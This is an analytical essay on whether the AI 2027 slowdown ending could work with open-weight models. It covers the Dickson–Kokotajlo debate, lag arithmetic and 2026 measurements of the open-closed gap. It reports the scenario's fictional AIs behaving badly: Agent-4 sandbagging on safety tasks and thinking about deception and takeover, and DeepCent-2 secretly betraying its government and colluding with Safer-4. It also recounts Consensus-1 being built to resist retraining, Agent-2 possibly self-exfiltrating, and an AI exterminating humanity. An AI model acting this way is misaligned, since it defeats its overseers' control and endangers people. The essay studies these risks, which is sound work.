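# Open-weight AI models and the feasibility of AI 2027's slowdown ending

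## What AI 2027's slowdown ending describes, and what open weights are

An open-weight AI model is a trained model that its developer publishes as a file anyone can download, run and change. A closed model stays on computers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and customers use it over the internet. In 2026 the strongest American models are closed, while the leading Chinese laboratories publish capable models for anyone to download. That difference bears on whether the United States could slow its AI development for safety and reach an agreement with China that both sides keep. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one way this might happen. In that ending, China's AI belongs to a single closed national project, and the agreement does not address downloadable models.

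### The scenario and its two endings

*AI 2027* is a forecast written as a story that runs from mid-2025 to about 2030. Its five authors published it on 3 April 2025 through the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the material to make it readable. The other three authors are Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean.

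The *AI 2027* team wrote the first few months of the story, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. According to the web edition, they also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The year in the title was their most likely date for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The forecast through the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The team readily admits that the rest is guesswork, and thinks progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story.

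The authors wrote the "race" ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them, and it finishes with an AI killing nearly everyone in 2030. For the slowdown ending, they went back to a fork in October 2027 and asked what would most likely leave humans in control from there. They think slowing down is the better choice at the fork, but they titled one appendix "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", reject many of the decisions in the ending, and concede that it relies on optimistic technical assumptions. The reviewer in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, was harsher and counted "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in it. The authors gave their actual advice in July 2026, when they urged the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown", as Axios' *First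 look* (2026) reported. The slowdown ending was not their plan, so a flaw in it does not refute one. It is still useful because it spells out who does what, with which machines, in more detail than most proposals do.

### From the vote on Agent-4 to the Safer models

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the field and uses each generation of its models to speed up research on the next. By September 2027 it is running about 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, and each copy is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from those its developer tried to train into it. The evidence for this is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to the model, it gets better at some safety tasks, as though it had been holding back, and probes of its internal workings keep flagging thoughts about deception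 and takeover. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4. The main argument for continuing is that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, also fictional, is only two months behind.

In AI 2027, a change of two committee votes leads to a different ending. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the race ending, where humans go extinct, and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, where they survive.

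OpenBrain first locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share, which forces them to write to one another in English that weaker models can read. The company brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from earlier weeks and put the same questions to each. The copies cannot coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. This convinces the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down and restart older models. Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, reasons in written English that people can follow. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but it cannot plot without someone noticing. It can speed up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

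The Americans nearly lose their lead as a result. In November 2027 the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the federal government direct private industry for national defence, to close the advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The merger depends on the consent of the rival chief executives, who bring no lawsuits and accept token payments and seats in the new structure. In that structure, five to ten executives share control with five to ten officials.

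Those chips let OpenBrain recover. Safer-2, which is readable and aligned, arrives in January 2028. Safer-3 follows in February, and Safer-4, a superintelligence vastly better than the best humans in every field, arrives in April.

The slowdown delays superintelligence by only about four months compared with the race ending, where it arrives in December 2027. China does not agree to slow down, although by February 2028 American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them are cutting its progress by 40%. The length of the American slowdown matters for open models. Those that trail the frontier by half a year have little time to catch up in four months, at least while they improve at an ordinary pace, but would have plenty if the slowdown lasted years.

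### The bargain of 2028

Diplomats first try for a deal in December 2027 and fail to reach one. American and Chinese models are about equally capable at that point, but OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's computing power, so Beijing expects to fall hopelessly behind. It wants a mutual slowdown and is considering war if it cannot get one. The options for a deal include a complete pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy.

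Kokotajlo and colleagues weigh four ways of checking such a deal. Spies and satellites are the weakest, because a country could hide a training run on a well-guarded server. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, which is simple and reliable but leaves a vast amount of equipment idle. Each country could instead register its advanced chips with the other and enclose them in tamper-resistant boxes that report what the chips are doing. Lie detectors built by AI might let each side question the other's officials, but politicians have obvious reasons to resist. The AIs in the story seem confident that a fairly aggressive version of the chip-monitoring scheme could work, but it fails because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in and neither trusts the devices to catch cheating.

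By the summer of 2028 AIs are doing the negotiating. At a June summit some of the American delegates wear earpieces that carry Safer-4's advice, and the Chinese consult their own new model, DeepCent-2, on laptops. The Americans warn that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can have its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. (Had DeepCent-2 been an open-weight model, the Americans could have downloaded it and looked for themselves.)

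In July DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4. It admits that it is misaligned, cares nothing for China and would betray the country for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs divide those resources, with the larger part going to Safer-4 and its American partners. They also draft a public peace treaty as a decoy, which gives both governments practically everything they want. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty.

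One mechanism enforces both agreements. The AIs design a successor, Consensus-1, that puts upholding the terms ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design tamper-evident chips that can run only Consensus-1. Factories start producing these chips in August 2028, and both countries replace their old ones at the same pace, under international monitoring, so that neither gains by quitting partway through. The replacement takes several months and doesn't need to cover every chip. Once Consensus-1 runs on most of a country's computing power, a government that wanted to cheat would first have to fight the AI in its own data centres, which would also be obliged to track down any hidden ones.

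The race ending includes almost the same arrangement. In 2029, two misaligned AIs design a Consensus-1 that inherits the aims of both, the chip replacement goes smoothly, and the new AI later wipes out humanity. The hardware can establish that a chip runs the agreed AI, but not whether that AI can be trusted. The slowdown ending solves that second problem earlier, with Safer-2, and only on the American side.

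Countries other than the US and China have no part in the deal. In autumn 2027 European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. Early in 2028 Russia hints at countermeasures and some Europeans call for their own AI effort, but they lack the ability to carry it out. The Middle East, Africa and South America look on. Foreign aid reaches poor countries after the treaty. Beijing would hardly have signed the treaty had it known that, around 2030, China's own AI systems would help bring down the Communist Party in a bloodless coup. Similar events follow elsewhere, and countries join a world government with United Nations branding and "obvious US control".

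### The Chinese side in numbers

China's weakness in the story is chips. In mid-2026 it has computing capacity equal to three million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. It has smuggled some of its chips, bought others in older versions, and made the rest at home with technology about three years behind. The General Secretary then decides to nationalise AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a collective under DeepCent to pool ideas, data and machines, and the state builds the collective a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

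| Time in the story | DeepCent compared with OpenBrain | China's AI computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | about six months behind | 12% of the world's; almost half works for the DeepCent collective |
| February 2027 | running the stolen Agent-2 | 40% of the national total is at Tianwan |
| August to October 2027 | two months behind | 10% of the world's; 60% of the national total is at Tianwan |
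| December 2027, slowdown ending | roughly level | one fifth of OpenBrain's |

China does much of its catching up between 2026 and 2027 through theft. In February 2027 Chinese intelligence, with help from an insider, copies the weights of Agent-2 from OpenBrain's data centres. The thieves take the file of about 2.5 terabytes in 25 pieces from 25 servers in under two hours. By December DeepCent works entirely inside the zone, behind defences strong enough to hold American hackers to a stalemate.

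The slowdown ending therefore describes a China with one project, one main site and one authority over both, where nobody releases an open-weight model.

Kokotajlo and colleagues mention an open model only once in the main story, in early 2026, when several rival public models match or surpass Agent-0, "including an open-weights model". Agent-0 was OpenBrain's best public model at the end of 2025, so the open model, whose maker is not named, trails by months. OpenBrain responds by releasing the stronger Agent-1, and the story does not mention the open model again. The slowdown ending comes closest to mentioning open models in a line about protesters, who "talk about UBI and open source" (UBI is universal basic income). It also names DeepSeek V3, a real Chinese model with published weights, but as an example of good engineering on too few chips. The ending's treaty has no clause about published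 models. Critics raised the omission in 2025, and Kokotajlo and colleagues defended it.

### Weights, and what their holder can do

A modern AI model is a large neural network, and its weights are the numbers it learns during training. A computer has the network predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with what follows, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over roughly an internet's worth of writing. Developers measure the computation in FLOP, the number of individual additions and multiplications. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and training the fictional Agent-0 takes 10²⁷, fifty times as many. The finished weights would fit on a few ordinary hard drives, and copying them costs almost nothing compared with training them.

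A company can release a model to the public without publishing its weights. OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini to everyone in July 2027, but the model runs on OpenBrain's servers, so the company can monitor its use, change it or withdraw it. An open-weight model is also not necessarily "open source" in the full sense. Its developer may keep the training data and code private, in which case people who download the model can run and modify it but can't rebuild it from scratch.

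Running a finished model, which is called inference, requires chips. OpenBrain uses 6% of its enormous computing budget to run 200,000 fast copies of Agent-3. Someone who downloaded the same weights onto a few servers could run only a tiny fraction as many copies, which would limit what they could do with the model. This limit loosens over time, because the same level of AI ability gets cheaper. Kokotajlo and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that its price falls about 50-fold a year.

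Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with far less computation than the original training. *AI 2027* illustrates why it worries people. Before the release of Agent-3-mini, an outside evaluator fine-tunes it on publicly available data about biological weapons, which OpenBrain had removed from the training material. The model then looks frighteningly good at guiding amateurs through the design of a weapon. The government in the story believes that terrorists who got hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. It accepts the release because the model resists attempts to trick it and because the weights stay on OpenBrain's machines. An open-weight model's weights are public from the day of release, and anyone who can fine-tune it can try to weaken its resistance to tricks.

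In distillation, developers train one model to imitate the outputs of another, usually a stronger and more expensive one. In AI 2027, Agent-3-mini is a distilled version of Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much to run and still outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, so even a company that guards its weights perfectly can pass on some of its model's ability to any customer who collects enough answers.

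### What the bargain takes for granted

The 2028 deal depends on assumptions, some of which AI 2027 defends in its appendices. It builds the others into the plot without arguing for them.

In the slowdown ending, very few actors remain by the time the AIs negotiate, because the US government has used the Defense Production Act to merge the main American developers into one project and China has done the same through nationalisation. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), an alternative scenario, notes that several American companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026, and it gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. A government might still merge three companies, or six, but it has no comparable way to merge everyone who has downloaded an open model's weights.

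In AI 2027, the important sites are known because large data centres are hard to miss, and most of China's computing power is next to one nuclear plant. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect both sides to hide some machines, but they think a deal could survive this because research depends on computing power. A secret site with 5% of the former capacity would advance at roughly 5% of the former speed. This argument is convincing for racing but much weaker for misuse, because someone with published weights does not need to make research progress to misuse a model. A cluster far too small to compete in research may be big enough to fine-tune and run an existing model.

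In the slowdown ending, people can still switch the models off. OpenBrain chooses to retire Agent-4, and the chip replacement retires every older model in the United States and China. In the alternative scenario with three American rivals, even the first step is in doubt because Agent-4 might resist. Both steps work because the parties own the machines that run all the copies that matter. No one can recall open weights once thousands of strangers have saved them. Replacing the chips could in principle leave those copies with nothing to run on, but only if the replacement extended to private owners and third countries, and the treaty in the story is between two governments.

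Finally, each signatory can bind everyone on its own side. Beijing owns DeepCent's chips, houses its researchers and controls what leaves the zone, so a Chinese promise about AI covers all the important Chinese AI. Even in the story, Beijing has less control than it appears to, since DeepCent-2 is bargaining against its owners. If China's AI instead came from separate laboratories that published their work, Beijing's control would fail sooner, even without an AI betraying it. The Chinese government could forbid the next release, but it could not take back the previous one, and an agreement it signed would not bind a user in Brazil or Ohio who already had the file.

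## The 2025 dispute over open models missing from AI 2027

In spring 2025, soon after AI 2027 came out, Andrew Dickson objected to the omission in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models … Don’t Include Open Source AI* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Dickson admired AI 2027 and was not calling for rules against open models. Dickson objected that three well-known forecasts, including AI 2027, treated the next few years as a struggle among one or two closed laboratories and their governments, even though anyone could already download DeepSeek V3 or Meta's Llama 4. Dickson would have accepted a scenario in which open models disappear, as long as it included an explanation of how.

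Of the three forecasters, only Leopold Aschenbrenner gave a reason. He argued in *Situational Awareness* that open models would fall further behind because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their discoveries. Dickson replied that Epoch estimated the gap at about a year and that it seemed to be shrinking. Dickson also wrote that AI 2027 never mentions open models. AI 2027 does mention an unnamed one in early 2026, but this error does little to weaken Dickson's argument.

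### Why a slowdown could be worse than a race

Part of Dickson's case would apply in any future. The developer of an open model can't monitor how people use it or cut off a dangerous user, and the users include governments that could never train such a model themselves. North Korea, Iran or Russia could combine a year-old open model with their own hackers, weapons and computers. They would have a motive to do so if they feared the balance of power was about to shift permanently.

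Dickson's claim about slowdowns bears more directly on an American pause. Dickson accepted that slowing down could well make a leading laboratory less likely to lose control of its own AI. But some catastrophes require much less than superintelligence, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to design. During a slowdown, open models keep getting closer to being able to give such help, while "we have longer to wait for the superintelligent AI policeman to arrive", by which Dickson meant a far stronger AI that might catch the people misusing them.

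Dickson took an example from the slowdown ending, in which testers in February 2028 ask Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do. It offers plans for a mirror-life organism, a microbe built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which would probably destroy the biosphere. If open models trail by a year, Dickson reasoned, practically anyone could have a model with that ability by February 2029. Models that could help make a dangerous virus would be public earlier, since a virus is much easier to make.

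The same reasoning applies to loss of control. In 2027, OpenBrain's staff fear losing control of their models. A year later, other people would be running equally capable models without safeguards, and some would deliberately give the models control. Dickson asked how a rogue AI could be terrifying in 2027 but not worth mentioning in 2028.

### Kokotajlo's replies

Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the comments under Dickson's post, and said twice that he was not confident. On biological weapons, he argued that the open models of 2025 to 2027 would not be good enough to create a pandemic virus by themselves. They might help people somewhat, but few groups want to create one. He said he would change his mind if he saw evidence of, for example, ten groups that would love to build such a virus and lacked only the know-how an AI could supply. Dickson did not offer any. Kokotajlo was also persuasive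 about assassination by drone, which Dickson had listed among the dangers. He pointed out that an assassin can fly the drone by hand, and that any AI small enough to fit on board would be an image recogniser, not a language model.

The fact that few people want to commit mass killings is less reassuring once models improve. If a model were as dangerous as the story's Agent-3-mini, a single group with access to it would be enough to carry one out.

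Kokotajlo replied mainly that AI would advance too fast for open models to matter. A year is already a long time in AI, he wrote, but "during the intelligence explosion it is so long that it means irrelevance". An intelligence explosion is a period in which AIs improve AI at an ever faster rate. His co-author Scott Alexander made the same argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). In the scenario, open models trail closed ones by a year or two, and the explosion takes a year or two, so when the closed models pass human level, the open ones are only somewhat better than the best models of 2025. Alexander concluded that open models could not act as a check on superintelligence.

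Dickson asked for a survey or a paper to support this. Kokotajlo had no survey and would not have trusted one, since hardly anyone had thought seriously about takeoff speeds. He pointed instead to the research published alongside the scenario. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts from an AI that codes as well as the best human engineer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in bulk. It estimates how long humans working without AI help, and with a fixed supply of chips, would need to reach each later milestone. The median guesses are four years to build an AI that matches the best human AI researcher in every respect, another 19 to build one that is vastly better, and another 95 to reach superintelligence.

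AI help shortens all of this. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it speeds up software research 5-fold at the first milestone, then 25-fold, 250-fold and 2,000-fold. In their simulation, these speedups compress more than a century of human work into about a year, from March 2027 to April 2028. But their 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, and they later warned that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. A one-year lag may well be irrelevant in a one-year takeoff, but it would matter in a ten-year takeoff, which is also within their range.

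Kokotajlo next argued that superintelligence would contain any misuse. He supposed that in 2028 "some minor lab somewhere" releases an open model equal to the best one of February 2027. By then the authorities would have an army of superintelligences with access to American intelligence data and would probably find any terrorists using the model. If the terrorists made mirror life anyway, the superintelligences would know how to stop it or at least keep people safe.

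The model Kokotajlo had in mind is roughly Agent-2. In the story, Agent-2 is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, and OpenBrain's safety team finds that it might be able to copy itself onto hacked servers and evade detection. OpenBrain cites such dangers when it decides not to release Agent-2, but AI 2027 makes clear that its real motive is to concentrate on its own AI research. Kokotajlo therefore concedes in his reply that such a model could be public within a year or two, and his argument depends on defenders being much stronger by then.

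Dickson returned to this in February 2026 in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*. Dickson argued that to catch misuse of open models everywhere, the United States would have to monitor most of the world's open-model users by about 2028 and be ready to use force against them. In Dickson's view, other countries would be unlikely to agree to that, superintelligence would not by itself make it politically possible, and Kokotajlo and colleagues should have included something so large in the scenario. The ending does include a superintelligent surveillance system, "which some would call dystopian", but it appears only in 2029, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say nothing about foreign users of open models.

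Dickson's strongest objection was about timing. In early 2026 the leading models could already give some help with biological weapons, but the superintelligences that were supposed to guard against such misuse did not exist.

Kokotajlo also doubted that anyone would publish such a model, given the obvious risks. Alexander expected restraint because he thought governments would become alarmed about AI-assisted hacking before AI-assisted biological weapons. Coding ability was improving especially fast, hackers need no laboratory, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. Once governments were alarmed, he predicted, companies such as Meta and DeepSeek would come under pressure to hold back models until they could be sure that people couldn't use them for hacking. The prediction was reasonable, but the leading Chinese laboratories were still publishing open models in 2026.

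Kokotajlo replied that the scenario left this out because space was very limited. He thought that in the race ending, the leaders would realistically carry out first strikes on any terrorist groups or rival companies that posed a real threat, but that probably none would pose one, so "It didn't seem worth talking about." He encouraged Dickson to write a three-page alternative. Lack of space is a fair reason for the omission if the missing material would not change the outcome, which depends on the argument about speed.

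### What a one-year lag amounts to

Simple arithmetic helps to test that argument. Let one unit of progress be what AI developers achieve in a month at their normal pace. Suppose the best open model starts L units behind the best closed one. If the closed leader moves at v times the normal pace and the open follower at w times, then after t months the leader has advanced by vt and the follower by wt. The distance between them is

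gap = L + (v − w)t

If the follower is faster, it catches up after L/(w − v) months. The table uses Dickson's lag of 12 months.

| Case | v | w | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Gap after 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 | 1 | 66 | 120 | 228 |
| Both at normal pace | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Full American halt | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | −12 |
| American halt, follower at half pace | 0 | 0.5 | 9 | 6 | 0 |

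After a year of racing, the open model is 120 months of ordinary progress behind, which can fairly be called "irrelevance". If the Americans stop completely, the gap closes in 12 months, and after two years the open model is a year ahead. If the open model also slows to half its normal pace, it takes 24 months to catch up. Both catch-up times shrink in proportion to the lag. Dickson's 2026 essay assumed a lag of six to twelve months, and a six-month lag would halve them.

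The open follower reaches the leader's current level in L/w months, which is 12 at the normal pace, whether the leader races or halts completely. Racing therefore doesn't delay when today's most dangerous ability becomes public. It only gives the leader a much stronger AI by then. Kokotajlo's "irrelevance" is thus about relative strength, and the stronger AI protects people only if the leader uses it to defend them.

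A halt can still help defence. For 12 months, the authorities would have the dangerous ability and the public would not, and the authorities could use that time to fix software or prepare vaccines. Slowing the follower to half pace would give them 24 months. But they would have to do the work with the AI they already had.

The formula treats w as independent of v, which is too simple. Open developers learn from the leader, partly by distilling its models, so they might slow down if the leader stopped releasing anything new. But they can also use their own models for research, and some improvements are cheap. One commenter under Dickson's post pointed to a $4,500 fine-tune that made a tiny model competitive with frontier models in high-school mathematics, though it was terrible at everything else.

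### How far the Safer models rescue the reply

AI progress never comes close to stopping (v = 0) in the slowdown ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that half of ordinary AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from more computing power, and that AI systems doing research speed up only the first half. If these systems multiply the pace of algorithmic work by m, overall progress runs at v = (m + 1)/2 times the normal pace. In June 2027, m = 10, which gives the scenario's figure of about five times the normal pace.

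Safer-1, the weakest research assistant of the slowdown, has m = 20, so v is about 10, the same as the table's figure for the race. OpenBrain loses ground in October 2027, when it spends the month training a model less capable than the one it had in September, but this one-time loss does not slow its later pace. By February 2028, Safer-3 has m = 200, and v is about 100. An open developer working at the normal pace would then fall more than eight years further behind every month. Even if OpenBrain had done nothing for the four months by which the ending delays superintelligence, a 12-month gap would have shrunk only to eight months.

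These growth rates also count against Dickson's date of February 2029. The scenario's multipliers for June, August and September 2027 alone add up to about 44 months of ordinary progress, and Safer-3 is a better AI researcher than anything OpenBrain had in those months. An open developer who was a year behind in February 2027 and kept to the normal pace could not match Safer-3 before late 2031. To match it by February 2029, open developers would need their own takeoff, about as fast as OpenBrain's. Kokotajlo did not make this argument. He guessed that an open equivalent of the February 2027 model would arrive in 2028, which is consistent with open developers progressing at the normal pace.

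Within the story, the later acceleration rescues Kokotajlo's reply only if the open-weight developers are slow, and DeepCent is not. It is two months behind when OpenBrain slows down in October 2027 and roughly level by December, which is what the formula gives for a two-month lag (counted in months of DeepCent's own work) and a leader standing still. In February 2028 DeepCent's AI has m = 150, so w is about 75. The Americans gain another 25 units each month, or two years of ordinary progress, but DeepCent can cover that distance in about ten days. If American cyberattacks cut its pace by a further 40%, it needs a little over a month. OpenBrain's recovery keeps dangerous abilities out of public hands because DeepCent, the runner-up, keeps its weights secret. Had DeepCent published them, as China's leading laboratories do in 2026, something close to Safer-3 might have been on the internet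 by the spring of 2028.

The recovery also has to be quick. OpenBrain gets from Agent-4 to Safer-2 in about three months. Suppose this took two years instead, and the leader made no progress in that time while open developers continued at the normal pace. The open models would catch up after one year and be a year ahead after two. If the leader then resumed at ten times the normal pace, it would close the gap in about six weeks and regain its 12-month lead in under three months. But throughout the second year, anyone could have downloaded a model at least as capable as the leader's, and the superintelligent police would not yet have existed.

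*AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI 2027 team's December update, implies a smaller v in the period before AIs take over coding. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's earlier model had, largely because the team now expected less help from AI along the way. In early 2026, coding agents improved faster than the team expected, so the dates are far from settled. While v stays near 1, open models remain L months behind closed ones, and every new ability of the closed models becomes public after that delay.

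The verified slowdown that Kokotajlo and his co-authors proposed in July 2026 is more deliberate than the one in the story. According to Axios, they want companies in several countries to approach superintelligence slowly and to be transparent about "everything but the model weights". The leaders would keep v low on purpose, so a one-year lag becomes relevant. Either the developers of open models slow down too, or governments have to contain misuse without a superintelligence to help them.

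## Kimi K3 and the distance between open and closed models

In 2025, Dickson and Kokotajlo argued about a lag of roughly a year between closed and open models. By late 2026 several institutes had measured the lag, and nearly all found it shorter than that. The question had become pressing partly because of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched on 16 July 2026.

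### What Moonshot released

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese open model that startled investors in January 2025, had 671 billion, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). K3 is a "mixture of experts", a network split into many small parts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. It uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, and 104 billion of its parameters, according to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. This reduces the computation per word, but the hardware must still hold the whole model in memory. At half a byte per parameter, K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes and need the memory of 18 H100 chips. A hobbyist can't run that at home, but a company or a university can rent the chips.

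For its first eleven days, K3 was a closed model in practice. Moonshot sold access through its own service and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot could not. When the weights came out on 27 July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found seven providers already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

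K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison credited the company for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source". The clause may bring Moonshot some revenue from cloud companies, but Moonshot has no practical way to stop someone who downloads the weights and ignores the terms.

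### The scores at launch

Moonshot conceded that K3 trailed the two strongest closed models on the market, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it beat every other model in the comparison. K3 did outscore Fable 5 on some individual tests. It scored 88.3 on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, according to iFeng's *Kimi K3实测* (2026). That is almost four points above Fable 5 and half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, K3 scored 42 and Fable 5 scored 35. Citing only these two tests would give the impression that open models had overtaken Anthropic's best.

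Broader measures put K3 close behind. It scored 57.1 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, and ranked fourth in the world, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Fable 5 had scored 60 in June. K3 also came second to Fable 5 on the firm's test of office work by AI agents. But K3 was not cheap. Running the whole index on it cost $2,437, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* contrasts its pricing with that of R1, which sold as a cheap substitute.

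*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that some analysts thought K3 could narrow the American lead within "weeks". A week after the launch, British and American government testers published a much less favorable assessment of K3's hacking ability (see the cyber tests below). Both assessments can be right, since a model can be weeks behind at web design and many months behind at breaking into a browser.

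### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI has the most carefully defined general estimate of the gap, though the period it covers ends just before K3. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time since that date was the lag for that day, and the lag averaged four months.

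Epoch's estimate of the lag depends on what "significantly" means. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every score each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in as few as 5% of the resamples. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6, shows the difference. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6. On the plain scores, it had passed OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025), which was eight months older, but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), which was five months older. Epoch's more lenient rule gives a shorter lag because K2.6's score is uncertain by several points in either direction. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about what OpenAI gained in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

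The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. An open model that is four months behind on its release day will be six months behind two months later if no better open model has appeared. Epoch's daily average includes this growth between releases. Many other estimates compare only release dates, so they measure the gap at its smallest. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index to match GLM-5.2, a June 2026 model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with GPT-5.4, a closed model only 3.4 months older.

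Test scores can also overstate a model's ability if its developer trained it towards the test. Developers can train a model on questions similar to those in a public benchmark, but they can't do this with a private one. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Training to the test probably explains some of this difference, though public and private tests may also cover different skills. Epoch acknowledges the same problem and thinks it makes its own estimate of the gap too low.

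The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier in an evaluation published on 1 May (CAISI, 2026). Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* adds that the model was cheaper than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in hacking with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

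*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also argues that no fixed set of tests can track the gap across several generations of models. It points out that hardly anyone used R1 for paid work, whatever its scores, whereas K3 and Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Judged by paid work, the practical gap has narrowed considerably since early 2025. Epoch's estimate of the average gap, however, rose from three months in October 2025 to four months.

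The newest open model is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It took 93 days to match an American closed model on the Progress Index, a composite measure, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where K3 had been about three points behind Fable 5. Artificial Analysis revises the index from time to time, so the two gaps may not be comparable, but they suggest that closed models kept improving in the autumn.

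| Source | Open model | Basis of comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | best on each day | many benchmarks | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | best available | public benchmarks; private benchmarks | 4–6; 8–10 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's evaluations | about 8 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | 3.4 |
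| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | overall; hacking | 6; 4 |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | 3 |

Half a year is a reasonable estimate of how far released open models trail released closed ones. The three-month estimates mostly come from favorable results for open models on public tests, and the longest ones from private tests.

Chinese companies also keep some models closed. Epoch lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service, although many earlier Qwen models are open. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, a much larger model with 2.4 trillion parameters, three days after K3's launch. Tunguz counted it among the summer's open releases.

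None of these figures covers unreleased closed models. Epoch warns that leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, and it can't score a model that nobody outside the laboratory has tested. Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it. An open model that matches it six months after release is nine months behind what the company had. For misuse, the public lag is roughly the right measure, because it is the time defenders have between first seeing an ability in a closed model and its appearance in an open one. For a slowdown, the period of internal use also counts, because the laboratory would start the pause with its best internal model.

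### Has an open model reached the April level?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a test called "The Last Ones", which requires a model to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders or alarms, and its designers deliberately left a route through it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had beaten AISI's hardest network.

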